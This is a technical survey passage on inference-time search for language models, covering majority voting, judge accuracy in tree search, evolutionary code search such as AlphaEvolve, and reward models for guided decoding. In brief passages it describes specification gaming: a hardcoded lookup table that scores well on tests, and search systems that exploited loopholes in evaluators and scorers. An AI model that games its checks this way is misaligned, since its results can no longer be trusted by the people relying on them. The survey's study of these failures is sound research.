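Self-consistency applies majority voting to reasoning problems by sampling several chains of reasoning and returning the most common final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) used 40 samples per question and improved arithmetic accuracy over greedy decoding for all four models tested. With Google's PaLM-540B, accuracy on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

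Voting can work even when the generator is usually wrong. Suppose 30% of samples give the correct answer and the other 70% are spread evenly over seven wrong answers. Each wrong answer then gets about 10% of the votes, and with enough samples the correct one wins. But if one wrong answer gets 40% of the samples, more sampling makes the vote more likely to choose it. This helps explain why extra attempts improved voting so little in the MATH experiments.

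A tree search can also reward finished solutions by majority vote, as rStar does, according to Wei and colleagues. Voting requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or query results. It doesn't suit essays, because two correct essays will almost never match.

### Ratings from a prompted model

Tree of Thoughts and RAP ask a language model to rate unfinished solutions. A common test is Game of 24, in which the player makes 24 from four numbers by basic arithmetic, using each number exactly once. With the numbers 3, 5, 8 and 9, one unfinished solution starts with $3\times9=27$, leaving 5, 8 and 27, and another starts with $3\times8=24$, leaving 5, 9 and 24. A prompt can ask the model whether the remaining numbers can still make 24, and allow the replies "sure", "likely" and "impossible". The search converts the replies to numbers and extends the unfinished solutions with the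 highest ratings.

Only the first prefix can succeed, because $27-8+5=24$, while the second leaves 24, 5 and 9, which cannot be combined to make 24. A model that judges by appearance may still rate the second higher because it already contains the target number.

RAP also uses the language model to predict the result of each action. In a puzzle about stacking blocks, for example, the model would work out the new arrangement and rate the move. Neither method needs training data, but both depend on the model recognising mistakes it might make itself.

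### How accurate the ratings have to be

*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) measured how a judge's accuracy affects three search procedures. The generator, CodeLlama-13B, wrote SQL queries, or Python programs to solve mathematics problems. Re-ranking chose the best of five samples (best-of-n). Iterative correction revised the best program for up to ten rounds. Tree search extended programs by one line or SQL clause at a time and scored each extension by its best rollout. It used rollouts because, in early trials, language models struggled to rate unfinished programs directly.

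They first simulated judges of different quality. Each judge computed a score $s$ from the reference answer, then returned $s$ with probability $\tau$ and $1-s$ otherwise. At $\tau=0.8$ and below, tree search did worse than the other two methods. At 0.9, its accuracy rose sharply and it began to beat them. Iterative correction usually needed a perfect judge to improve on re-ranking.

Tree search is more sensitive to errors because it relies on many judgements in sequence. Chen and colleagues found that it rarely explored alternatives once a wrong partial program had received a high score. If a search needed five correct choices in a row, a judge that is right 80% of the time would get all five right 33% of the time, compared with 59% for a judge that is right 90% of the time.

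They then tested real language models as judges, asking whether a program was correct and scoring the program by the probability of a "Yes" answer. The table shows results on Spider. Pairwise accuracy is how often the judge scored a correct query above a wrong one.

| Judge | Pairwise accuracy | Re-ranking | Iterative correction | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 57.5% | 51.7% | 55.5% |
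| CodeLlama-13B with execution results | 83.6% | 65.5% | 62.0% | 62.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.0% | 58.3% | 52.7% | 56.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo with execution results | 90.0% | 67.0% | 67.5% | 66.0% |
| Simulated perfect judge | 100% | 71.0% | 76.0% | 76.2% |

Searching with the unaided ratings gave worse results than generating a single greedy query, which was correct 62.3% of the time. In 25 of 50 BIRD pairs that CodeLlama-13B misjudged, it gave the higher score to a query that could not run. Setting the score of such queries to zero and showing the judge the results of running the others improved every search method.

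GPT-3.5-Turbo reached 90% pairwise accuracy with this help, but tree search still did not beat re-ranking. One possible reason is that the simulated judges made errors at random, while a real judge may consistently overrate the same kind of wrong query. The 90% figure is therefore not a general threshold above which tree search is worth using. Tree search was significantly better than re-ranking only with the perfect judge, and only on Spider. It also took 296 seconds per BIRD question with CodeLlama-13B as the judge, compared with 17 seconds for re-ranking.

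These models date from 2023, and a better judge could change the result. GPT-4-Turbo already had a pairwise accuracy of 93.8% on the mathematics problems, though only about 76% on SQL, but it was too expensive to use in the full searches. With a scorer trained for the task, tree search can also do much better than best-of-n. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) reports about 84% for tree search on Game of 24, against 54% for best-of-n.

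Wei and colleagues report that tree search commonly improves on greedy decoding by 10% to 40% in mathematics and programming. But greedy decoding generates only one answer, so best-of-n with the same amount of computation is a fairer comparison.

### The share of tests passed

The share of tests passed doesn't depend on a language model's opinion, but its partial credit can lead a search into a dead end. Suppose the task is to compute the median of a list, and five of the ten tests use lists of even length, where the median is the average of the two middle values. The search has found these two programs:

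```
A  def median(x):
       known = {(1, 2, 9): 2, (4, 7): 5.5, ...}  # nine of the ten test lists
       return known.get(tuple(x), 0)

B  def median(x):
       s = sorted(x)
       return s[len(s) // 2]
```

Program A stores the answers to nine of the ten tests and scores 0.9. Program B uses the right method but doesn't average the two middle values, so it fails all five tests with lists of even length and scores 0.5. One small edit would make B correct. The easiest way to improve A is to store the tenth answer, which gives a perfect score to a program that is useless on any other list.

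A search that keeps only the best program discards B. If it later tries to replace A with a general method, it will reject every version that passes fewer than nine tests. Partial credit is worse here than a pass/fail check, which would have treated A and B alike. Hidden tests, a rule against stored answers, or keeping several different programs would help.

### Measured quantities

In many optimisation problems, a program can directly measure what the user wants to improve, such as the length of a delivery route or the size of a mathematical construction. This avoids some of the problems of test scores, but the search may still need partial credit for constructions that break a rule.

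Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026), in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, give a fully worked-out example. They looked for grids of zeros and ones with as many ones as possible, where no choice of three rows and three columns may contain a one at all nine crossings. The generator wrote programs that each produce two grids. The first has to obey the rule. It earns a point for each one it contains, with the points doubled if it equals the record and quadrupled if it beats it. The second may break the rule, and earns

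$$\frac12\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{v}{e}\right)$$

where $v$ is the number of violations and $e$ is the number expected if the ones were placed at random. For a grid of 11 by 21 with 116 ones, $e$ is about 446. A grid with 45 violations therefore earns 0.45, and one with 223 earns 0.25, though a hard check would reject both. The second grid can never earn more than half a point, so it mainly breaks ties between programs whose valid grids are equally good.

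The search settled three previously unknown maximum values, 116, 121 and 132, by finding grids that reach upper bounds other mathematicians had proved. It also reproduced four of the seven known values it attempted. Each grid size cost about $15 to $30.

The choice of measure affects how easily a search can improve. Georgiev and colleagues worked on a problem about cylinders that must all touch each other. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than counting the touching pairs, because the count doesn't change as two separate cylinders move closer together until they touch.

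### The AlphaEvolve loop

Bhan and colleagues used OpenEvolve, an open-source version of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a search that improves a pool of programs by having language models edit them and then running the results. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that runs each candidate and returns a score. The system then repeats four steps:

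1. *Selection.* It picks programs from the pool, favouring high scores while keeping some variety.
2. *Proposal.* It puts these programs and the user's advice into a prompt, and a language model writes a modified program.
3. *Evaluation.* The evaluator runs the new program within a fixed time limit and scores it.
4. *Storage.* The system adds the better new programs to the pool, where later rounds can select them.

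*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) names two ways to keep variety. Island models divide the pool into groups that evolve mostly separately, while MAP-Elites keeps the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one. In the median example, either method could keep program B in the pool despite its lower score. Google DeepMind (2025) also mixed generators, using the fast Gemini Flash to try many ideas and the stronger Gemini Pro for more considered suggestions.

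Every candidate is a complete program, so the search never has to score a prefix. It also doesn't have to get the opening right the first time, because a later edit can change any part of the program.

For most of their problems, Georgiev and colleagues evolved programs that search for a construction rather than output one directly. Each program receives the best construction so far and a time limit, such as 100 seconds, to improve it. The program's score is the score of the best construction it finds. Calling a language model is slow, but a single call can start a search that tries millions of constructions with little compute.

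### Results on 67 mathematical problems

Georgiev and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. It matched the best known results on most of them and improved several. In eleven dimensions, it arranged 593 spheres around a central one, where the previous record was 592. For one inequality about how a function overlaps with its mirror image, it lowered the best upper bound from 1.50992 to 1.5032.

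On a related inequality, a quick AlphaEvolve run raised the lower bound from 0.8892 to 0.8962. Two other researchers then reached 0.9016 with gradient-based optimisation. A longer AlphaEvolve run, in which gradient methods also worked well, reached 0.961. A single short run can therefore greatly understate what a search can achieve.

Expert advice also made a large difference. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve matched the best known size for a type of set only after the prompt stated that this size was possible. In another, it beat the known bound only after receiving code for a classical construction. Georgiev and colleagues say that setting up a problem usually took at most a few hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve also exploited loopholes in some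 evaluators.

### How much the search strategy contributes

These results do not show how much of the success comes from the evolutionary loop, because a strong generator with a good evaluator might do as well by independent sampling. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 self-evolving systems for recommendation and ranking, none of which had been compared with random search on an equal budget.

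Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, made the comparison on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems with $20 per method and problem. They tested ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, against two simple methods. One draws independent programs and keeps the best. The other, sequential sampling, shows the generator a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, without favouring those with high scores. Five of the problems give an idea of the results:

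| Problem | Better is | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent samples | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
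| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so some of these results could change with another run. AlphaEvolve remained far ahead on the kissing number problem, but it probably used a much larger budget and more expert knowledge.

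Changing how a problem was set up had a larger effect than changing the search method. On the uncertainty inequality problem, every method improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers rewrote the problem to cover a larger class of functions, all three methods they ran reached 0.3482 on the same budget.

*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) also edits good programs but does not maintain a pool of them. The method generates 64 or 512 edits of the best program so far, keeps the best result and repeats. On circle packing, it slightly beat AlphaEvolve and improved the published record in the ninth digit. On the minimum overlap problem, where lower is better, it scored 0.380898 against AlphaEvolve's 0.380923, though another system had already reached 0.380876. Adding more parent programs, separate populations or execution feedback gave no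 significant improvement on this problem.

On the problem about sets, the method and independent sampling both reached only 96% of AlphaEvolve's score. The starting program searched for sets of numbers below 250, while the best known sets contain numbers that may be in the millions. With a different generator and a prompt that described such sets, the method reached 99%.

Keeping only the best program should be risky, as the median example shows. It probably worked here because the evaluators measure the actual goal. A valid packing with larger circles is better by definition, whereas a program that passes more tests may be further from being correct.

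### Counting the cost of each attempt

Editing a program usually uses more tokens than writing one from scratch, because the prompt for an edit contains earlier programs. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured the difference over 600 runs of three evolutionary methods on five tasks. Each new program took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens with evolution and 4,000 to 6,000 with independent sampling. Comparisons with equal numbers of programs therefore gave evolution about six times as much computation.

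After the researchers removed programs that exploited the scorers, evolution's lead over independent sampling with equal tokens was at most 5% in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and task. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it was 23% to 28%. The goal in that problem is to place points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues explain that good solutions to it can be improved many times, while on the other tasks a fresh program is almost as good as an edited one. They consider these margins lower bounds because evolution was still improving at the largest budget compared, while independent sampling had almost stopped improving.

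*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) found a clearer benefit for evolution on programs that manage mobile networks. With 64 programs per run, all three evolutionary variants kept improving, while independent prompting gained little after the first few attempts. The experiment measured its budget in programs instead of tokens, but giving independent prompting more tokens might not have closed the gap, since it had nearly stopped improving.

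The ranking of evolutionary methods also depends on how much computation they get. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), Oved, Pony and colleagues ran each method from 40 separate starts, with 200 rounds per start. In planning data transfers, EvoX was the worst of three methods with one start and the best with all 40. In scheduling language model requests, EvoX did best with about 60 rounds per start, so the computation used for further rounds would have been better used on new starts.

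### When the score is noisy

A search can also choose badly because its scores vary by chance. Gideoni and colleagues used several methods to design programs that call a language model repeatedly to solve AIME problems. Each program's score was its average accuracy over three runs. The winning programs scored well during the search, but all of them did worse than a simple majority vote on the test problems. When the researchers scored the programs again with ten runs, the apparent difference between ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling disappeared.

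Suppose a search runs each program three times on 30 problems, which gives 90 answers per program. If a program's true accuracy is 50%, its measured accuracy has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. Among 50 equally good programs, the highest measured score would then be about 12 points too high on average, and the search would select that program even though it is no better than the rest. More runs per program reduce the error but leave less of the budget for new programs. Gideoni and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating in stages, which made the choice more reliable without using too much of the budget.

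## Learned reward models

A program can measure the distance between two spheres, but it can't determine whether a reply is helpful or a line of reasoning is sound. To score qualities like these, developers train a model on examples that people, programs or other models have judged, and a search uses the model's predictions as rewards. The model can score answers to new requests that have no tests or reference answer. The meaning of its score depends on the labels in its training data.

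According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), developers usually build a reward model by taking an existing language model and replacing its last layer, which gives a probability for every token, with one that outputs a single number. They then train the model on one of several kinds of label.

### Preference models

A preference model learns from pairs of answers to the same request, with a record of which answer a person preferred. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, which comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons:

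$$L=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y^+$ the preferred answer, $y^-$ the other answer and $r$ the model's score. Applying $\sigma$ to the difference in scores gives the predicted probability that a person prefers $y^+$. This probability is 73% when $y^+$ scores one point higher and 88% when it scores two points higher.

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same request, so adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change it. A search can therefore use the scores to rank candidates for one request, but a fixed threshold for a "good" answer may correspond to different levels of quality on different requests.

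Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, trained a preference model on HH-RLHF, a public dataset with 112,000 training examples in which crowd workers chose the more helpful and harmless of two replies. On pairs held back from training, the model agreed with the human choice 74.58% of the time. Some of its errors may reflect disagreement between people.

### Outcome models

An outcome reward model predicts whether a finished answer is correct. To train one, developers generate many answers to questions with known solutions and compare each final answer with the reference, as *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes. Each answer gets a label $\ell$ of 1 or 0, and training minimises the cross-entropy between the label and the predicted probability $r$:

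$$L=-\big[\ell\log r+(1-\ell)\log(1-r)\big]$$

Labels based only on the final answer are easy to collect because nobody has to read the reasoning. But a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning gets the same label as a sound one.

Developers often train an outcome model to predict the label at every token of the answer, not only at the end. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) does this. Partway through an answer, the model has only the text so far, so it learns to predict whether an answer that begins this way will turn out correct. It therefore acts as a value model on prefixes, at least for text like the generator's own.

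### Process models

A process reward model scores each step. It needs a label for every step in its training data, and these labels can come from people, rollouts or another language model.

For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to label steps in solutions to MATH problems. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers could mark an ambiguous step as neutral. The researchers preferred to show them solutions that reached a wrong answer but that the best reward model so far had rated highly, because labelling obvious mistakes would have taught the model little.

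Math-Shepherd replaces the labellers with rollouts. The generator completes the solution several times from each step, and a program compares the final answers with the reference. A step counts as correct if at least one completion reaches the right answer, and as incorrect otherwise (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*). A variant uses the share of successful completions as a graded label.

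This takes a lot of computation. *Better Process Supervision* used 15 solutions per question and 8 rollouts per step, so ten-step solutions would need about 1,200 completions per question. OmegaPRM, which Liu and colleagues describe, reduces the number by using binary search to find the first error. If completions from the middle of a solution still succeed, the error probably comes later. A 16-step solution takes about four checks instead of 16.

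The labels are also noisy. Suppose completions from a step succeed 10% of the time. With eight rollouts, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-0.9^8$, or 57%, so the rule labels the step as correct 57% of the time. That success rate could come from a wrong step from which the generator sometimes recovers, or from a correct step on a problem that is hard for the generator. *SCAN* (2025) treats this noise and the compute needed for rollouts as the two main problems with the method.

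A language model can also read the solution and label its steps directly. In *PRO-Step* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model labelled the steps of a system that answers questions by searching for documents. The researchers also labelled the steps in 50 of the system's attempts, and their labels matched 84% of the model's.

### A correct step and a promising prefix

Rollouts measure how likely a prefix is to succeed, which is not the same as whether its latest step is correct. Take the question of what remainder $7^{100}$ leaves when divided by 5. Two unfinished solutions, written here for illustration, begin like this:

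```
A  Multiply 7 by itself until we reach 7^100.
   7^2 = 49, 7^3 = 343, 7^4 = 2401.

B  7^4 = 2401 leaves remainder 1.
   100 = 4 × 20, so we need the remainder of 1^20.
```

A is correct, but a generator that continues this way has to do 96 more multiplications with ever longer numbers and will probably make a mistake. B contains an error, since 100 is $4\times25$, but it still leads to the correct answer, 1, because 1 to any power is 1. A process model that judges steps should accept A and reject B, while a value model should give B the higher score.

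If only the final answer matters, a search should prefer B, since the ideal prefix score is the expected future reward. If someone will read or reuse the reasoning, the error in B matters. Some models therefore predict both. Shen and colleagues, for mathematics, add a step's correctness reward $r_t$ to a discounted reward for the final answer and average over $M$ rollouts:

$$V_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(r_t+\gamma^{\,n-t}z_m\right)$$

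Here $z_m$ is 1 if rollout $m$ ends in the correct answer, $n$ is the number of steps and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so success many steps later counts for less. Liu and colleagues also describe models with separate outputs for correctness and future success, which can distinguish very different steps that would get the same score if the two predictions were added.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared the sources of labels by training seven-billion-parameter process reward models on each. They tested the models with best-of-8 selection on seven mathematics benchmarks and on ProcessBench, where a model must identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The ProcessBench F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on solutions with an error and the accuracy on solutions without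 one.

| Source of labels | Training examples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The order reverses between the two tests. Human labels were by far the best for finding errors, despite the smaller dataset, while rollout labels were slightly better for choosing answers in the best-of-8 test. That test counts any solution with the right final answer as correct, even if the reasoning is flawed, so it favours models that predict the outcome. None of the three beat a majority vote, which scored 66.2%.

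Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40% of the data, and a model trained on this subset found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

### Judges that write out their reasoning

A generative reward model writes an assessment before it gives a score. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built one called ThinkPRM by taking models that already reason at length and training them to check solutions step by step.

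They first tried prompting such models without any training. Changing a few words in the prompt could shift the F1 score on ProcessBench by three to four points. Many assessments contained no usable verdict, because the model tried to solve the problem instead, repeated itself or reached the token limit.

To fix this, they had QwQ-32B-Preview write assessments of solutions from PRM800K. They kept 1,000 assessments that were correctly formatted, were not too long, and matched the human label on every step. These contain about 8,000 step labels. Training even the largest of their four models on this data took four and a half hours on one GPU.

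For comparison, they trained the same base models as ordinary process models, which output only numbers, on all 712,000 labels in PRM800K. ThinkPRM did better in most of the tests:

- On ProcessBench, it scored up to 8 F1 points higher.
- In beam search on 100 MATH problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter version led by about 5 percentage points. It also beat the same model used as a judge without training.
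- In best-of-n on 86 physics questions, it led by 8%, and on 200 programming problems by 4.5%, although it had trained only on mathematics.

The search results come from small samples. A difference of eight percentage points on 86 questions is about seven questions, and five points on 100 problems is five problems. ThinkPRM also learned from more than its small number of human labels, because a strong reasoning model wrote its training texts. The ordinary process models did not have this help. The comparison supports training on written assessments, but it does not show that 8,000 labels alone contain as much information as 712,000.

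The researchers trained the judge on assessments that matched every step label. When they instead kept those that were right only about the final answer, they had almost twice as many examples, but the judge did substantially worse in beam search.

ThinkPRM's scores come from the probabilities of words such as "yes" and "no", which tend to be close to 0 or 1, so many candidates get nearly the same score. An error in judging one step can also affect later judgments, because the model is more likely to reject later steps once it has called one incorrect. Writing an assessment takes much more computation than producing a number.

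### Re-ranking finished answers

Best-of-n with a process model requires combining each answer's step scores into one score. If a solution's four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, the lowest score is 0.2, the product 0.15, the average 0.73 and the last score 0.9. One bad step is enough to make the lowest score and the product low, but the average can stay high. The last score works if the model bases it on the whole solution. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the lowest score in its best-of-8 tests.

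*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared these rules for combining step scores with Zhang and colleagues' process model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Using the last step's score gave an average accuracy of 72.7%, and the lowest score, the product and the average were all within a percentage point of that. Adding up the scores gave 67.6%, probably because a sum favours answers with more steps. Taking the highest score gave 68.8%, since one good step is weak evidence that the rest are correct.

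### Tree search against best-of-n

Process models seem well suited to beam search and tree search because they can score every prefix. Cinquin and colleagues tested whether guiding search with them gives better answers, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the generator on 23 mathematics benchmarks, from school exercises to the AIME competition. The paper calls these benchmarks "23 problems".

| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated |
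|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, last score | 72.7% | 82 million |
| Majority vote among 8 | 71.4% | 82 million |
| Beam search, four beams | 71.9% | 210 million |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 million |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 652 million |
| Coverage: at least one of 8 is correct | 79.8% | 82 million |

Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search did not differ significantly from best-of-8, but they generated about 2.5 and 11 times as many tokens, respectively. Greedy best-first search, which always extends the highest-scoring prefix anywhere in the tree, reached a finished answer only 53% of the time.

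The scores became less reliable further from the end of a solution. Their correlation with whether the final answer was correct was about 0.5 near the end and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. The version of Monte Carlo tree search in this study uses only the scores of finished answers, which may explain why it had the best average rank of the tree searches across the benchmarks.

Searching more widely for high-scoring steps didn't help either. Keeping the best of 6 candidate next steps each time gave 71.6%, and keeping the best of 20 gave 71.2%. Cinquin and colleagues also designed a method that samples next steps until the expected gain in score falls below a set threshold. It reached 71.4%, significantly below best-of-8. If the score had been a good estimate of future success, choosing from more steps should have improved the result.

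One benchmark, MMLU-STEM, lowers the average for Monte Carlo tree search, which scored 31.7% on it, compared with 74.0% for best-of-8. Without that benchmark, its average would be 73.0%, slightly above the 72.6% of best-of-8. On the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, tree search solved 15 and best-of-8 solved 9. Tree search may therefore help on hard problems when computation is plentiful, but 60 problems are too few to be sure, and the study covers only one generator and one reward model.

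*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb et al., 2025) divides a reply into blocks of equal length, generates several candidates for each block and keeps the one with the highest reward. It generates more candidates for early blocks, for example 6, 3, 2 and 1 instead of 3 for each. In tests with eight generators on four prompt sets (two about harmful content, one about film reviews, and GSM8K), it beat best-of-30 with an equal budget in 31 of the 32 combinations. With Mistral-7B on GSM8K, its win rate over ordinary generation was 77.2%, compared with 53.7% for best-of-30.

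These results do not necessarily contradict those of Cinquin and colleagues. Their reward model was trained partly on GSM8K, and their generator already solved over 96% of its problems, which left almost no room for improvement. Most generators in the blockwise experiments were much weaker at mathematics. Guided search may be most useful when the generator makes early mistakes and the reward model is accurate enough on that type of problem to detect them.

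### Adding a reward to the next-token scores

A reward model can also guide the choice of every token. Khanov and colleagues take the $k$ most probable next tokens and give each token $a$ the score

$$\log p(a\mid s)+w\,r(sa)$$

where $s$ is the prefix and $w$ sets how strongly the reward counts. The method, ARGS, then takes the token with the highest score or samples in proportion to the exponentials of the scores. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.6 and a reward of 0, and another has a probability of 0.2 and a reward of 1. With $w=1.5$, the scores are $-0.51$ and $-0.11$, so ARGS chooses the second token.

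With $k=10$, the reward model scores ten prefixes for every token, or 1,280 for a 128-token reply. Reusing earlier computation keeps this manageable. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) measured an average of 14 seconds per reply.

On HH-RLHF, ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding. That figure comes from the same reward model that guided the search, so it would rise even if that model rewarded the wrong things. As a separate test, Khanov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 300 pairs of replies, and it preferred the ARGS reply or rated the two equal in 64.33% of pairs. When $w$ was too large, the replies became less coherent and eventually the average reward fell too.

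### Why a model trained on finished answers can misjudge prefixes

The exact rule for sampling from the target distribution has almost the same form as the ARGS score, but it adds $\log V(sa)$, which depends on all the ways the answer could continue, instead of $w\,r(sa)$. ARGS would therefore be exact if $w\,r(sa)$ matched $\log V(sa)$ for every prefix, but there is no reason to expect this from a preference model trained on finished answers.

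Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained on complete answers can give a prefix any score, because the Bradley-Terry loss contains only the scores of finished answers. Suppose people prefer "I'm sorry to hear that. Try restarting the router." to "Not my problem." A model that scores these replies 2 and 0 fits the comparison well, whether it scores the prefix "I'm sorry to" at 5, 0 or $-5$.

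In one example, a reward model scores every prefix zero and gives the full reward only at the last token. It ranks finished answers perfectly, but it gives all candidate next tokens the same score until the end, so the search is unguided for nearly the whole reply.

The theorem shows what can happen, but real models often do better. A neural network tends to give similar scores to similar texts, and Quamar and colleagues found a positive correlation between the scores of partial and complete replies. Still, a search that relies on the scores of partial replies depends on behaviour that the model was not trained for.

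Rashid and colleagues fix the problem by training on prefixes as well. They cut both answers in a pair to the same length and label the prefix of the preferred answer as preferred. With enough data, the difference in score between two prefixes then reflects how often a finished answer that starts with one is preferred to a finished answer that starts with the other. In their experiments, the method did better than ARGS and about as well as training the generator itself on the comparisons. Its token probabilities still do not exactly match the target distribution.

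*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) trains a reward model to give a prefix the same score as its best possible completion. This score resembles an admissible score in A* and could have the same weakness of barely differing between prefixes.

### Reward models that score tokens

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, build the reward model so that it scores tokens from the start. The reward model is itself a language model $\pi_r$, and an answer's reward is the sum of the log-probabilities it gives to the tokens:

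$$r(x,y)=\sum_t\log\pi_r(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Training uses ordinary comparisons of finished answers. It puts this sum, multiplied by a constant, into the Bradley-Terry loss. During generation, the probability of each next token is proportional to

$$p(a\mid s)\,\pi_r(a\mid s)^{\lambda}$$

For example, if the generator gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the reward model gives them 0.2 and 0.8, and $\lambda=1$, the products are 0.12 and 0.32. After rescaling, the tokens have probabilities of 27% and 73%. Each model scores the whole vocabulary in one run, instead of scoring candidate tokens one by one.

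A reward that is a sum of log-probabilities can express the same preferences as any other reward function. Subtracting a constant that depends only on the request turns any reward into a log-probability, and this does not change the Bradley-Terry loss. But rescaling the probabilities at every token distorts the distribution over replies, much as masking with a grammar does, so the finished replies only approximately follow the target distribution.

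Xu and colleagues compared four methods on 300 HH-RLHF prompts, using seven-billion-parameter generators and reward models. The reference was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the generator on the preference comparisons. GPT-4 judged the replies. The table counts a tie as half a win, so 50% means equal quality.

| Method | What the reward model scores | Wins against DPO | Seconds for 128 tokens |
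|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | the unfinished reply | 26.9% | 7.7 |
| Transfer-Q | the reply after about 20 more tokens | 33.7% | 130.5 |
| CARDS | the reply after each short segment | 41.9% | 87.1 |
| GenARM | the next token | 51.4% | 7.3 |

The first three methods use a reward model trained on finished answers. GenARM was as fast as ARGS and the only one to match DPO, which fits the explanation that the others do worse because their prefix scores are poor. In another experiment, ARGS often produced gibberish as its replies got longer.

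A small reward model can also guide a much larger generator. GenARM used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to guide the 70-billion-parameter Tulu2, and gained more than 70% of the improvement that DPO achieved by training the large model. It also beat best-of-16, which needs 16 replies from the large model instead of one. A language model again judged the replies.

All of these methods can only choose among continuations that are reasonably likely under the generator. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) tries to get around this limit. It computes how changes to the text would affect the reward and uses the result to insert a few tokens that steer the generator towards better replies.

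### Reward-guided decoding in a recommender system

*Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in use at Kuaishou, a Chinese technology company. The system's generator recommends an item by writing a short sequence of codes that identifies it. Beam search by probability alone favours items that resemble users' past choices, and it can discard a more valuable item after the first code, before any re-ranking.

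The system therefore adds a reward to the log-probability of each code. A small model that reuses the generator's internal activations predicts feedback such as clicks and gifts. The company can change how much each type of feedback counts without retraining the generator. Yang and colleagues report consistent improvements with real users, which is stronger evidence than another model's ratings. However, the system learns from plentiful user feedback and writes only a few codes per item, so its success does not show that the method works for long answers.

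### Tasks with no available check

A learned reward model is often the only graded signal linked to human judgement when the goal is helpfulness, harmlessness or good teaching. These qualities can't be checked by running a program, comparing with a reference answer or voting on a short final answer.

Shen and colleagues get step scores for such tasks in different ways. For engaging explanations in mathematics, they adjust a language model judge to match a few human ratings, complete the solution several times from each step, and label the step as good if the judge approves of most completions. In a tutoring conversation, a completion would need a real student to respond, so the judge rates the conversation so far. For general questions, which have no clear steps, they score partial answers with a preference model meant for finished ones, which has the weakness that Rashid and colleagues identified.

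In one study, guided search helped most where a program could check the answers, as in mathematics. For subjective qualities, training the generator on several goals at once helped more than search did. Noisy rewards may explain the difference, since search repeatedly picks the option with the highest score, and that score may be wrong.

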